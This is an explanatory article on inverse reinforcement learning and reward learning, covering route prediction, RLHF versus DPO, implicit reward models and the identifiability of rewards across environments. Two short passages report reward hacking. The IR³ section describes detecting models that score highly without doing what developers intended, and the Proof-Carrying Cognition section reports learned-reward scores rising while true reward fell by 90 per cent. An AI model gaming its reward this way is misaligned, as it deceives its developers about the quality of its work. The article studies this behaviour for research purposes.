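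| Reward | Correct routes, driving | Correct routes, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned, linear in road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Learned, one number per road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Learned, neural network plus one number per segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

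The learned rows all use the researchers' own algorithm, which treats the traveller as softmax-rational for the first few steps and assumes the best route after that. With the largest reward, it beat the next-best inverse method by only about 0.2 percentage points in each column, so the choice of reward mattered much more than the algorithm. Using ten softmax steps gave the best routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy.

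For the worldwide driving model, accuracy rose from 42.8 per cent with the hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent. This is the 16 per cent relative improvement mentioned in the first section, and the 24 per cent figure is for two-wheelers. Training took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster of graphics chips. Even the best model's routes differed somewhere from those of about half of all drivers, although they overlapped heavily.

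These results do not favour simple rewards. At worldwide scale, the linear reward has 3,900 parameters, the neural network has 144,000, and the version with one parameter per segment has 360 million, more than the number of training trips. A penalty on the size of the per-segment parameters keeps most of them near zero, but the reward with the most parameters was still the most accurate. Part of its gain comes from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the data listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to correct for this from drivers' behaviour. Parameters like this one compensate for faulty data and have little to do with anyone's goals.

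The study didn't compare against a cloned policy or report accuracy for different numbers of trips, so we can't tell from it whether inferring a reward took fewer demonstrations than copying turns would have. Barnes and colleagues preferred rewards for practical reasons. One is the smaller size described in the previous section, since the same rewards serve every destination. They can also compute the rewards once, store them and answer each request with a fast search for the best route, whereas they would have to run a learned policy again at every junction of every route.

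## Does learning a reward first help in training language models?

Two standard ways of training a language model on human judgements differ mainly in whether they fit a reward first. Researchers have often compared the two, a kind of comparison missing from the Google Maps study, and fitting a reward first usually produces the better model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues ask why this happens when an argument from information theory suggests that the extra step can only make the model worse.

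A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In Markov decision process terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token. The dynamics add the chosen token to the end of the text. They are known exactly and involve no chance, so a learner that infers a reward needs no data to learn them.

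### Learning from comparisons

Training on human data usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The model learns to make each token of a good answer probable, given the text before it.

The next stage often uses comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Both may be poor, so a comparison doesn't show what a good answer looks like, but unlike a demonstration it includes an example of something worse. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that

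P(annotator prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. This treats the annotator as a softmax-rational demonstrator with only two actions. The probability of a demonstration depends on the rewards of all the texts the person could have written instead, whereas the probability of a comparison depends on just two rewards. Fitting a reward to comparisons is therefore ordinary logistic regression, with no planning involved.

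There are two main ways to use the comparisons:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, a network that gives a score to a whole answer. It then trains the policy to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It adjusts the policy so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones.

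RLHF passes the comparisons through a reward model before they reach the policy. It is puzzling that this would help, because processing data can lose information but can't add any. The policy writes new answers during reinforcement learning, but the reward model that scores them learned only from the original comparisons. Letting the learner experience its own mistakes helped Bagnell's cloned driver, since a driver can steer back to the middle of the road. It has no obvious benefit here, because a language model normally can't delete a token it has written.

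The same puzzle arises for demonstrations, where the choice is between behaviour cloning and inferring a reward first.

### When both routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes coincide if the reward models and the policies can represent the same things. For every policy π, define a reward equal to the log probability of the whole text:

r_π(text) = sum over tokens of ln π(token | text so far)

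This is the reward from earlier sections that only restates the policy. Suppose the available reward models are exactly these, and that both routes find the best solution. The proof then has two steps:

1. Fitting a reward and fitting a policy now minimise the same loss over the same set. If π̂ is the best policy, the best reward is r_π̂.
2. The softmax-rational policy for a reward r gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r). For r_π̂ this is exp(ln π̂(text)) = π̂(text), so reinforcement learning returns π̂.

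For example, if annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 80 per cent of comparisons, the fitted rewards differ by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The softmax-rational policy for these rewards makes answer 1 four times as probable as answer 2. The direct route sets ln π(answer 1) − ln π(answer 2) to 1.39, which gives the same ratio.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, whichever answers they cover. A second version includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and holds if the set of policies contains the best possible one.

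### The summarisation experiment

To see whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on about 117,000 posts with summaries.
2. Starting from that checkpoint, run DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. This is the offline route, because the training data is fixed in advance.
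3. Starting from the same checkpoint and using the same comparisons, train a reward model. It has the same network as the policy, except that a new final layer outputs a single score.
4. For each post in the comparison data, sample 25 summaries from the policy and score them with the reward model. Treat the best and the worst as a new comparison, and run DPO on these pairs. This is the online route.

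Both routes used DPO with the same settings, so only the training pairs differed. GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 held-out posts, and the researchers repeated the training three times.

The online route won consistently, with a win rate 10 to 12 points higher at every amount of comparison data tested. With 600 posts, the sampling error in a win rate is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data, and improved it more than a second pass through the original comparisons did. The improvement also appeared in the training objective, which does not involve GPT-4o.

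They then tested several explanations for the gap:

| Proposed explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|
| The policy's own samples carry extra information | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons |
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the starting model | Both routes used the same penalty, and in earlier studies a stronger penalty did not fully close the gap |
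| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from a single model |
| Reward models generalise better to new text | They did, but this leaves open why two networks with the same starting point and data should differ |

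The test with comparisons from a single model also gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers replaced the human data with pairs of summaries written by the fine-tuned starting model, and GPT-4o picked the winners. An online round from that starting model did only about as well as offline DPO. The advantage appeared only when the online round came after offline DPO. Part of the original 10 to 12 point advantage may come from training on the policy's own outputs, even though the reward model adds no information about human preferences.

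To test the last explanation, they compared the reward model with a policy's scores for whole texts. The reward model predicted held-out comparisons more accurately and was better at picking the best of several new summaries.

### Searching among simple rewards

Swamy and colleagues propose that the advantage comes from the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Their explanation assumes that the reward is simpler than the policy that is optimal for it, and that neural networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both.

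Under these assumptions, the first stage of RLHF tends to find a simple reward, and the second stage finds a policy that is optimal for it. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. If DPO could be limited to the same small set, it would find the same policy, given that the set contains suitable solutions. But nobody knows a convenient way to impose that limit except by learning the reward first.

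This is Ng and Russell's argument for inferring rewards, except that they relied on the set of rewards being much smaller than the set of policies. Here the two sets are about the same size, because the reward model and the policy are nearly the same network. The advantage of learning a reward first therefore has to come from the way networks learn, which is why the argument needs the second assumption. There is a good deal of evidence that large networks favour simple functions, but researchers disagree about why.

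An obvious objection is that a reward and its softmax-rational policy determine each other, so learning one should be no harder than learning the other. The answer is that a policy's scores for the next token behave like a Q-function. Ignoring the penalty for leaving the starting model, the optimal policy is

π(token | text so far) proportional to exp(Q(text so far, token))

Q(text so far, token) = ln(sum over all ways to finish the text of exp(r(finished text)))

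A reward model only has to score a finished text, but a policy needs a score for every possible next token, and that score depends on everything that could follow. The Q-function gives these next-token scores. Turning a reward into a policy takes planning, while a softmax is enough for a Q-function. Learning the Q-function therefore involves the same difficulty as learning the policy. DPO learns a Q-function, even though its formula looks like a reward.

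Suppose answers are two words long, the reward is 2 if the second word is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and the penalty for leaving the starting model has a weight of 1. With this penalty, the sum in the Q-function becomes an average over the starting model's continuations. If the starting model follows a first word with "yes" half the time, that word's Q-value is ln(0.5e² + 0.5) ≈ 1.43. The Q-value falls to 0.49 if "yes" follows 10 per cent of the time, and to 0.06 at 1 per cent. The optimal policy therefore needs a different number for each first word in the vocabulary, even though the reward is a single rule about the second word.

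Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove a result of this kind for two-token answers. Their reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but the corresponding Q-function can depend on all of them. With n comparisons, the squared error of a suitable reward learner shrinks in proportion to k ln d / n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. In one study they cite, about 5 per cent of the features were enough for a good reward model. With 4,096 features, that would make k about 205 and k ln d about 1,700, so the reward learner would need slightly less than half as much data, ignoring constants. Achieving the k ln d / n rate requires searching over subsets of features, which is usually impractical. For a practical method, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of k ln d / n, which is better than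 d/n only when data is scarce.

They also trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons about safety and answer quality. The separate reward model outperformed the implicit one in DPO when comparisons were scarce, as the theory suggests.

Learning a reward first can also make results worse. Shi and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network is too limited to represent the best policy. If instead the reward model is too limited but the policy network can represent the best policy, DPO does at least as well as RLHF because it can fit that policy directly. Their small experiments matched both predictions.

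### Two tasks designed to close the gap

If the explanation is right, summaries should be easier to judge than to write. Swamy and colleagues tested this by using reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of the same size, and a larger one was not clearly better.

They then looked for tasks on which learning a reward first should not help. One was to summarise each post in at most two words. With so few tokens there is little planning to do, so the Q-function is about as simple as the reward. GPT-4o wrote the training summaries, chose between them and judged the results on 6,000 posts. A round of online training after offline DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

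The other task kept the full-length summaries but used ROUGE-L as the reward. This score measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A reward model can't compute it for a post without storing the human summary, and a policy that had stored the summary could copy it out, so judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. The online round produced no gain, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

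The explanation predicts these results, but neither test changes only the relative difficulty of judging and writing. A two-word summary also leaves less room for one model to do better than another. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have learned the score badly, which would make its rankings of little use however hard the policy was to learn. The two-word test is more convincing because GPT-4o's preferences there are presumably still learnable.

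All these experiments used the same collection of Reddit posts, and most relied on GPT-4o as the judge. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The general finding that online training does better has much wider support. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists several studies in which standard DPO does worse than online methods. DPO improves considerably when researchers periodically collect new comparisons from the updated model, and in one study this worked better than fully online DPO.

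The gap may narrow as models grow. *Aletheia* (2026) compares ways of training models to judge computer code. When the models had to pick the best of several programs, the advantage of online reinforcement learning over offline DPO fell from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 points at 14 billion. These models were learning to verify code, so the result can't be applied directly to models that write summaries.

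### Is the problem difficulty or wording?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for why separate reward models are more accurate. It compares two ways of getting a score from the same network. An explicit reward model adds a layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward model uses DPO's formula, which scores an answer by the change in its log probability since the start of training.

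Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit models are less accurate because they have to learn to generate. If so, these models should do badly on problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The researchers trained Pythia models with one billion parameters to tell correct routes from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit model was right 99.3 per cent of the time and the explicit model 98.0 per cent, but the implicit model never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

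This is possible because the implicit score depends on the change in probability. Suppose the starting model gives a correct route a probability of one in a billion, and training raises this to one in a hundred million. The tenfold increase can be enough to separate correct routes from incorrect ones, but the model will still almost never write a correct one. Razin and colleagues prove that, in general, a fixed multiplicative increase is enough to separate them.

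They attribute the difference in accuracy to wording instead. Training an implicit model raises the probability of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of other tokens with the same meaning. In one test, they trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. When they paraphrased the answers, the explicit model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit model got only about 2 per cent right.

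They also trained six models of one to eight billion parameters on comparisons of general chat answers, with these average accuracies:

| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on mathematics and code, so a separate reward model isn't always the more accurate one.

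These findings weaken part of the case for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues had attributed the lower accuracy of implicit models to the greater complexity of what they must learn, but the Hamiltonian models learned to verify without learning to generate. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a generation-verification gap could still explain why the policies themselves differ in quality. Their own explanation may also account for some of that difference. It accounts less well for the results with two-word summaries, because Razin and colleagues prove that the problem with wording can occur even when answers are a single token long. Both effects probably contribute to the advantage of RLHF, but the experiments so far don't show how much each matters.

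### Reasoning and agent tasks

If learning a reward first helps because it avoids the difficulty of planning, it should help more with long reasoning problems and with agents that take many steps. Some results suggest this, but most of them compare learners trained on different data.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to solve problems within H tokens. One copies n correct worked solutions from an expert. The other samples n solutions from the model and learns from labels marking each one right or wrong. The shortfall can be of order H/√n with copying and is of order H/n with labels. If n grows in proportion to H, the difference grows with √H, so quadrupling the token budget doubles it.

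The proof assumes that correct solutions vary, for example in length, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing a better-than-average one. A learner that copies solutions then has to reproduce all the variation, including the long-winded solutions, whereas one that uses rewards can concentrate on what earns more reward. Methods that use labels or a verifier also did better in experiments on mathematics problems with models of 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters. This is good evidence for using rewards in reasoning, but Setlur and colleagues don't assume that judging is easier to learn than solving. The labels on the model's own solutions also provide new information, which the summarisation experiment deliberately excluded.

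A small reward model may not be good enough for such problems. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to judge its own answers did not improve the policy further. The study concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the model it trains. The size of the reward model hardly mattered for the Reddit summaries, though. It probably matters more here because judging a mathematical answer can require doing much of the mathematics.

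In robot experiments, adding a separate verifier helped greatly when the right action was unclear. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, trained simulated robots to open objects whose appearance doesn't reveal how they open. A policy that took earlier attempts into account failed on 20 per cent of objects. When a simpler policy proposed several actions and a verifier used the earlier attempts to choose among them, the failure rate was 2 per cent. The verifier had learned from scored examples that included failures, so here too the comparison involves more than whether a learner fits the reward or the policy first.

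Long training against a learned reward can undo the benefit. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, trained a model against a fixed reward model and measured its true reward by running the programs it wrote. The reward model's score kept rising, but the true reward fell by 90 per cent. Updating the reward model with execution results for a tenth of the outputs kept the true reward six times as high as with the fixed reward model. The summarisation experiment avoided most of this danger because its online rounds only chose among 25 samples per post.

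### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning in its original sense, which starts from demonstrations, to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews this work. Two 2024 studies, one by Sun and van der Schaar and one by Wulfmeier and colleagues, found that learning interactively from demonstrations did better than plain supervised fine-tuning. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) reports that learning a reward model and a policy together from demonstrations alone also improved on supervised fine-tuning.

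Generating samples is not enough to produce such a gain. The method SPIN treats the human answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of it makes the same update, on average, as supervised fine-tuning. The extra term in the update lowers the probability of the model's own samples, but it averages to zero across all samples because the probabilities must sum to 1.

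Learning a reward restricted to a few features can improve a language model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal describe each answer by a small set of features and train a classifier to separate human answers from the model's own. The classifier provides an explicit reward, much like the discriminator in GAIL, but this reward is easier to inspect because it uses few features. Using it to rank answers or to train the policy improved both untuned models and models already trained with supervised fine-tuning. The method can also train a single model to adapt its answers to the preferences of different audiences.

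### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to trained language models, treating the model as the demonstrator. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) argues that because the reward models used in training are opaque, a reward inferred from the finished model's behaviour could help people understand what training has encouraged.

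*IR³* (2026) does this by comparing a model's outputs before and after RLHF, in order to detect reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score highly without doing what its developers wanted. It assumes that training changed the probability of each answer according to

π_after(answer) = π_before(answer) × exp(R(answer)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Like the similar constant in guided cost learning, Z is too hard to compute directly. The method avoids this by mixing one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier one, and training a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability it gives to each candidate is exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over all the candidates, so Z cancels. For example, if the trained model's answer has a reward of 2 and three earlier answers have rewards of 0, the network picks the right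 one with a probability of about 71 per cent.

Rearranging the formula gives R = ln(π_after / π_before), plus a constant for each prompt. The ideal solution therefore contains the same information as the change in the model's probabilities, which DPO also uses as its implicit reward. Unlike DPO, *IR³* puts this information into a separate network that people can examine. The recovered reward may not resemble the one used in training, and this is hard to check when the original is unknown.

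*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) infers a reward from a language model whose original reward is known. The researchers train a reward model to score how toxic a comment is, then use it to fine-tune the language model with RLHF. They can then compare the reward they infer from the fine-tuned model with the original and see which of the original's properties it has captured.

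## How much of the reward does behaviour reveal, and does it carry over to new surroundings?

An inferred reward can differ from the original even when the observer knows the dynamics and the discount factor, has unlimited data, and is right about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. This is because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and together they form the feasible reward set. Only some of them would also produce the right behaviour in other surroundings.

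### Changes that behaviour cannot detect

To cover every case, let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, written R(s, a, s′). Four kinds of change can leave behaviour exactly as it was:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- An added constant raises or lowers every reward by the same amount.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is any function of the state.
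- Redistribution divides an action's reward differently among its possible next states but keeps the expected reward the same. If a button leads to A or B with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome is equivalent to 0 for A and 2 for B. The reward for an outcome that never happens can take any value.

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. In the two-room world with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 0 in A and 5 in B. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, and each later step in B subtracts 0.5. An agent that stays in B for good loses 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, which cancels the gain. The discounted additions sum to 0 for any route that starts in A and to −5 for any route that starts in B, so they don't change how the agent's choices rank. Adding a constant is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.

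Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive scaling and potential shaping always preserve the best policy. No other change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the task. An observer who knows the dynamics can identify other changes that preserve the best policy, so more rewards fit the behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that a perfect optimiser's policy is consistent with every reward that has the same best actions as the true reward in every state. This result assumes that the demonstrator sometimes uses each action that ties for best. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere also fits.

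A softmax-rational demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an optimal one, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on how much reward each one loses. If the observer knows the temperature β, which sets how random the choices are, they can also detect rescaling of the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that only potential shaping (including added constants) and redistribution then stay hidden.

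| Change | Does a perfect optimiser's behaviour reveal it? | Does softmax-rational behaviour reveal it? | Can it change the best policy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | No | Yes, if the observer knows β | Only if the new task adds rewards of its own |
| Added constant | No | No | Only if the agent can end the run early |
| Potential shaping | No | No | Only if the discount factor changes, or if the learner stores the reward by state and action |
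| Redistribution | No | No | Yes |

### Two observations and four unknowns

For softmax-rational behaviour there is a formula for every reward that fits. The demonstrator's choice probabilities are π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β). Taking logarithms, replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of V(s′)), and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = β ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected value of v(s′))

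The observer knows the agent's policy π but not its value function v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that v can be any function of the state. For each choice of v, there is exactly one reward under which the agent follows π and has v as its value function.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent constraints. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

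Take the demonstrator from earlier, which reaches B on 90 per cent of its moves from either room, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the reward may depend on the button as well as the room, there are four unknown rewards. The observer has only two facts, the log-odds of the two buttons in each room. These three rewards all fit:

| Choice of v | "Switch" in A | "Stay" in A | "Stay" in B | "Switch" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
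| 0 in both rooms | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 23.03 in A, 25.47 in B | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 20 in A, 0 in B | 19.89 | −0.30 | −0.11 | −20.30 |

The first reward only restates the policy. The second depends only on the room and matches the earlier estimate of 2.44. Under the third, the agent receives a large reward for leaving A and a slightly larger penalty for going back.

### Swapping the buttons

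Now someone swaps the effects of the two buttons, as in the first section. Three learners know about the swap, and each plans with one of the three rewards.

The learner that rewards being in B adapts, and 90 per cent of its moves still end there. The learner that rewards the presses themselves keeps pressing the same buttons, so 90 per cent of its moves now end in A. The third learner does even worse, because it collects 19.89 every time it presses "switch" in A, and the press now leaves it in A, so it can repeat this forever.

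The third reward fails because the learner stored it by state and action. Before the rewiring, "19.89 for pressing 'switch' in A" and "19.89 for going from A to B" described the same event. The second description still works after the rewiring. The other two rewards would also work if the learner had stored them as rewards for movements. Potential shaping is harmless when it refers to the state the agent actually reaches, but does harm when the learner works out that state from the old dynamics and builds the result into the reward for an action.

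If the reward depends on both the button and the next state, the demonstrations don't constrain the reward for pressing "switch" in A and staying in A, because that never happened before the rewiring. A learner could have assigned it 100 or −100 without affecting the fit, and after the rewiring this number determines what the learner does. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly can have any expected value. They conclude that demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee transfer to another if the reward may depend on the next state.

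### How precisely the reward must be known

Whether these ambiguities matter depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data are sufficient for a given use if any two rewards the data cannot distinguish are equally good for it.

In the two rooms, for example, knowing that B is better is enough to pick the best buttons, but not to predict how much the demonstrator would give up to leave A or what it will do after the rewiring.

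The same approach can compare demonstrations with other kinds of data. This table assumes unlimited data:

| What the observer sees | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A perfect optimiser's policy | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| A softmax-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards the agent can never reach |
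| Noisy comparisons of any parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible moves |

The last two rows assume that the person comparing runs makes mistakes at the softmax rate, as in the Bradley-Terry model. These noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one run is than another. Perfect comparisons may show that run X is better than run Y and Y is better than run Z, but not whether Y is better than an even chance of X or Z, which matters when actions have random outcomes.

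Most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, with perfect comparisons as the main exception. But Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning in practice often doesn't reach the best policy. It may therefore be safer to learn a reward that ranks all policies correctly, including mediocre ones.

### Assuming that only the state matters

The simplest way to reduce the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two rooms, this leaves only the rewards 0 and 2.44 from the formula, or the same pair with a constant added to both.

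The data can contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the room. Under that assumption, both buttons in a room earn the same immediate reward, so the odds of heading for B depend only on how much better it is to be in B next than in A, and must be the same from either room. No state-only reward would fit a demonstrator that headed for B on 80 per cent of its moves from A and 90 per cent from B. Such a demonstrator might, for example, dislike pressing "switch", which would make it less likely to leave either room on any given move. Equal odds are consistent with a state-only reward but don't prove it, since the other two rewards in the table also produce equal odds.

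Behaviour does not always determine a unique reward, even when the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can lead to either of them in one step. If actions have no random outcomes, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. If outcomes are random, the same holds provided each state has enough actions with sufficiently different effects.

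The two rooms pass this test because A can lead to either room, but a world that always alternates between day states and night states fails it. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every day state and subtracting 10 from the reward of every night state changes no decision, because each night's discounted penalty (0.9 × 10 = 9) cancels the previous day's bonus. The added rewards could change the agent's decisions if it later found a way to skip the night.

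AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, relies on a result of this kind. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state, and the states are linked, the learned reward carries over to any dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu, Luo and Levine do not state precisely what role the choice of actions plays in these conditions. For example, if there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its goal.

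Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to carry over to all dynamics. This is too strong, because a state-only reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) also carries over, as long as s′ is the state the agent actually reaches.

### A second environment, or a deadline

An observer who doesn't want to assume a state-only reward can watch the demonstrator in more than one setting. Suppose the demonstrator has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If its reward depends only on being in B, it now reaches B on 77 per cent of its moves, because the benefit of arriving there counts for less. If its reward depends on the presses, it still reaches B on 90 per cent.

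The formula turns this difference into a reward. Let d be v(B) − v(A) when the discount factor is 0.9, and d′ the same difference when it is 0.5. Both settings must give the same rewards, and that leads to two equations:

- Comparing the two buttons in a room gives ln 9 − 0.9d = 1.22 − 0.5d′, where 1.22 is the log-odds of 77 per cent.
- Comparing moves to B from the two rooms gives d = d′.

Together they give 0.4d = 0.98, so d is 2.44. Putting this back into the formula shows that the buttons don't affect the reward and that B is worth 2.44 more than A. If the demonstrator had still reached B on 90 per cent of its moves, d would have been 0, and the rewards would have been for pressing the buttons.

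Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two settings determines the reward up to a constant whenever the settings differ enough for equations like these to have a single solution. The settings can differ in their dynamics instead of the discount factor. In the two rooms, for example, watching the demonstrator before and after the rewiring is also enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result to study what observers can learn from several demonstrators in different environments.

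Small differences between settings are of little practical use. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the observer would have to divide the change in log-odds by 0.01 to find d. An error of 0.05 in the measured log-odds would then become an error of 5 in d, twice its true value.

A deadline can also remove the ambiguity. Suppose the demonstrator gets exactly two presses and its reward does not change between them. No later reward follows the last press, so the odds in each room show how its two buttons differ in immediate reward. On the first press, the odds also depend on how much better it is to make the last press in B than in A, which links the rewards of the two rooms. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which observing such a policy at every step determines the reward up to a constant. Earlier results about which rewards behaviour can identify covered finite sets of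 states and actions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended them to continuous ones.

### Tasks chosen by the observer

An observer who can design the tasks can learn the reward much faster. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who performs many tasks. Each task has its own known reward, and the person always adds the same private reward to it. In their driving example, a reward for parallel parking is easy to write but leaves out courtesy, so an agent that maximises it might box in the neighbouring cars. The private reward contains the principles, such as courtesy, that the person follows on every drive.

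The analysis assumes that the agent is a perfect optimiser whose private reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. One state, the reference state, has a reward of 0. In every other state, the agent can stay or go to the reference state for good. The observer then changes the task reward and watches which option the agent takes.

Suppose A is the reference state and the private reward for B is 0.3:

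1. With no task reward, the person stays in B, so the private reward is at least 0.
2. With a task reward of −0.5 in B, the person leaves, so the private reward is at most 0.5.
3. With a task reward of −0.25, the person stays, so the private reward is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each demonstration halves the range of possible values for a state's reward, and the observer can run this search for every state at once. Seven tasks are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the task rewards provide a known unit of comparison, the demonstrations also reveal the scale of the reward, which normally can't be inferred from a perfect optimiser's behaviour.

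Results are weaker if the observer cannot choose the tasks. If the same task keeps coming up, the person's reward may never become clear, but the agent can simply copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count the agent's mistakes, meaning the times its performance falls short by more than ε. After each mistake, the person shows it what to do. Their algorithm keeps a region of possible rewards and plans with the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out about half of the region. With d unknown reward weights, the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes in total, even if an adversary picks the tasks. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks the agent faces. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d.

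### AIRL in changed environments

Fu and colleagues tested whether AIRL's rewards carry over in practice by learning a reward in one environment, changing the dynamics, and training a new policy on that reward.

The first experiments used small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state carried a reward. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, and the policy trained on it was optimal under new random dynamics. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

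In the next test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only with AIRL and a state-only reward did the agent reach the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged it to follow its old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used the simulated four-legged "ant". After learning a reward from a healthy ant that ran forwards, the researchers shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it needed a different way of moving. These are average scores over five runs:

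| What controlled the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant with GAIL | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on a state-only reward from adversarial guided cost learning | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its two working legs, while the copied policy did not move it forwards at all. Training on the learned reward still achieved only 41 per cent of the score achieved by training on the true reward. The result for guided cost learning provides little evidence about transfer, because that method also performed badly in most of the original environments.

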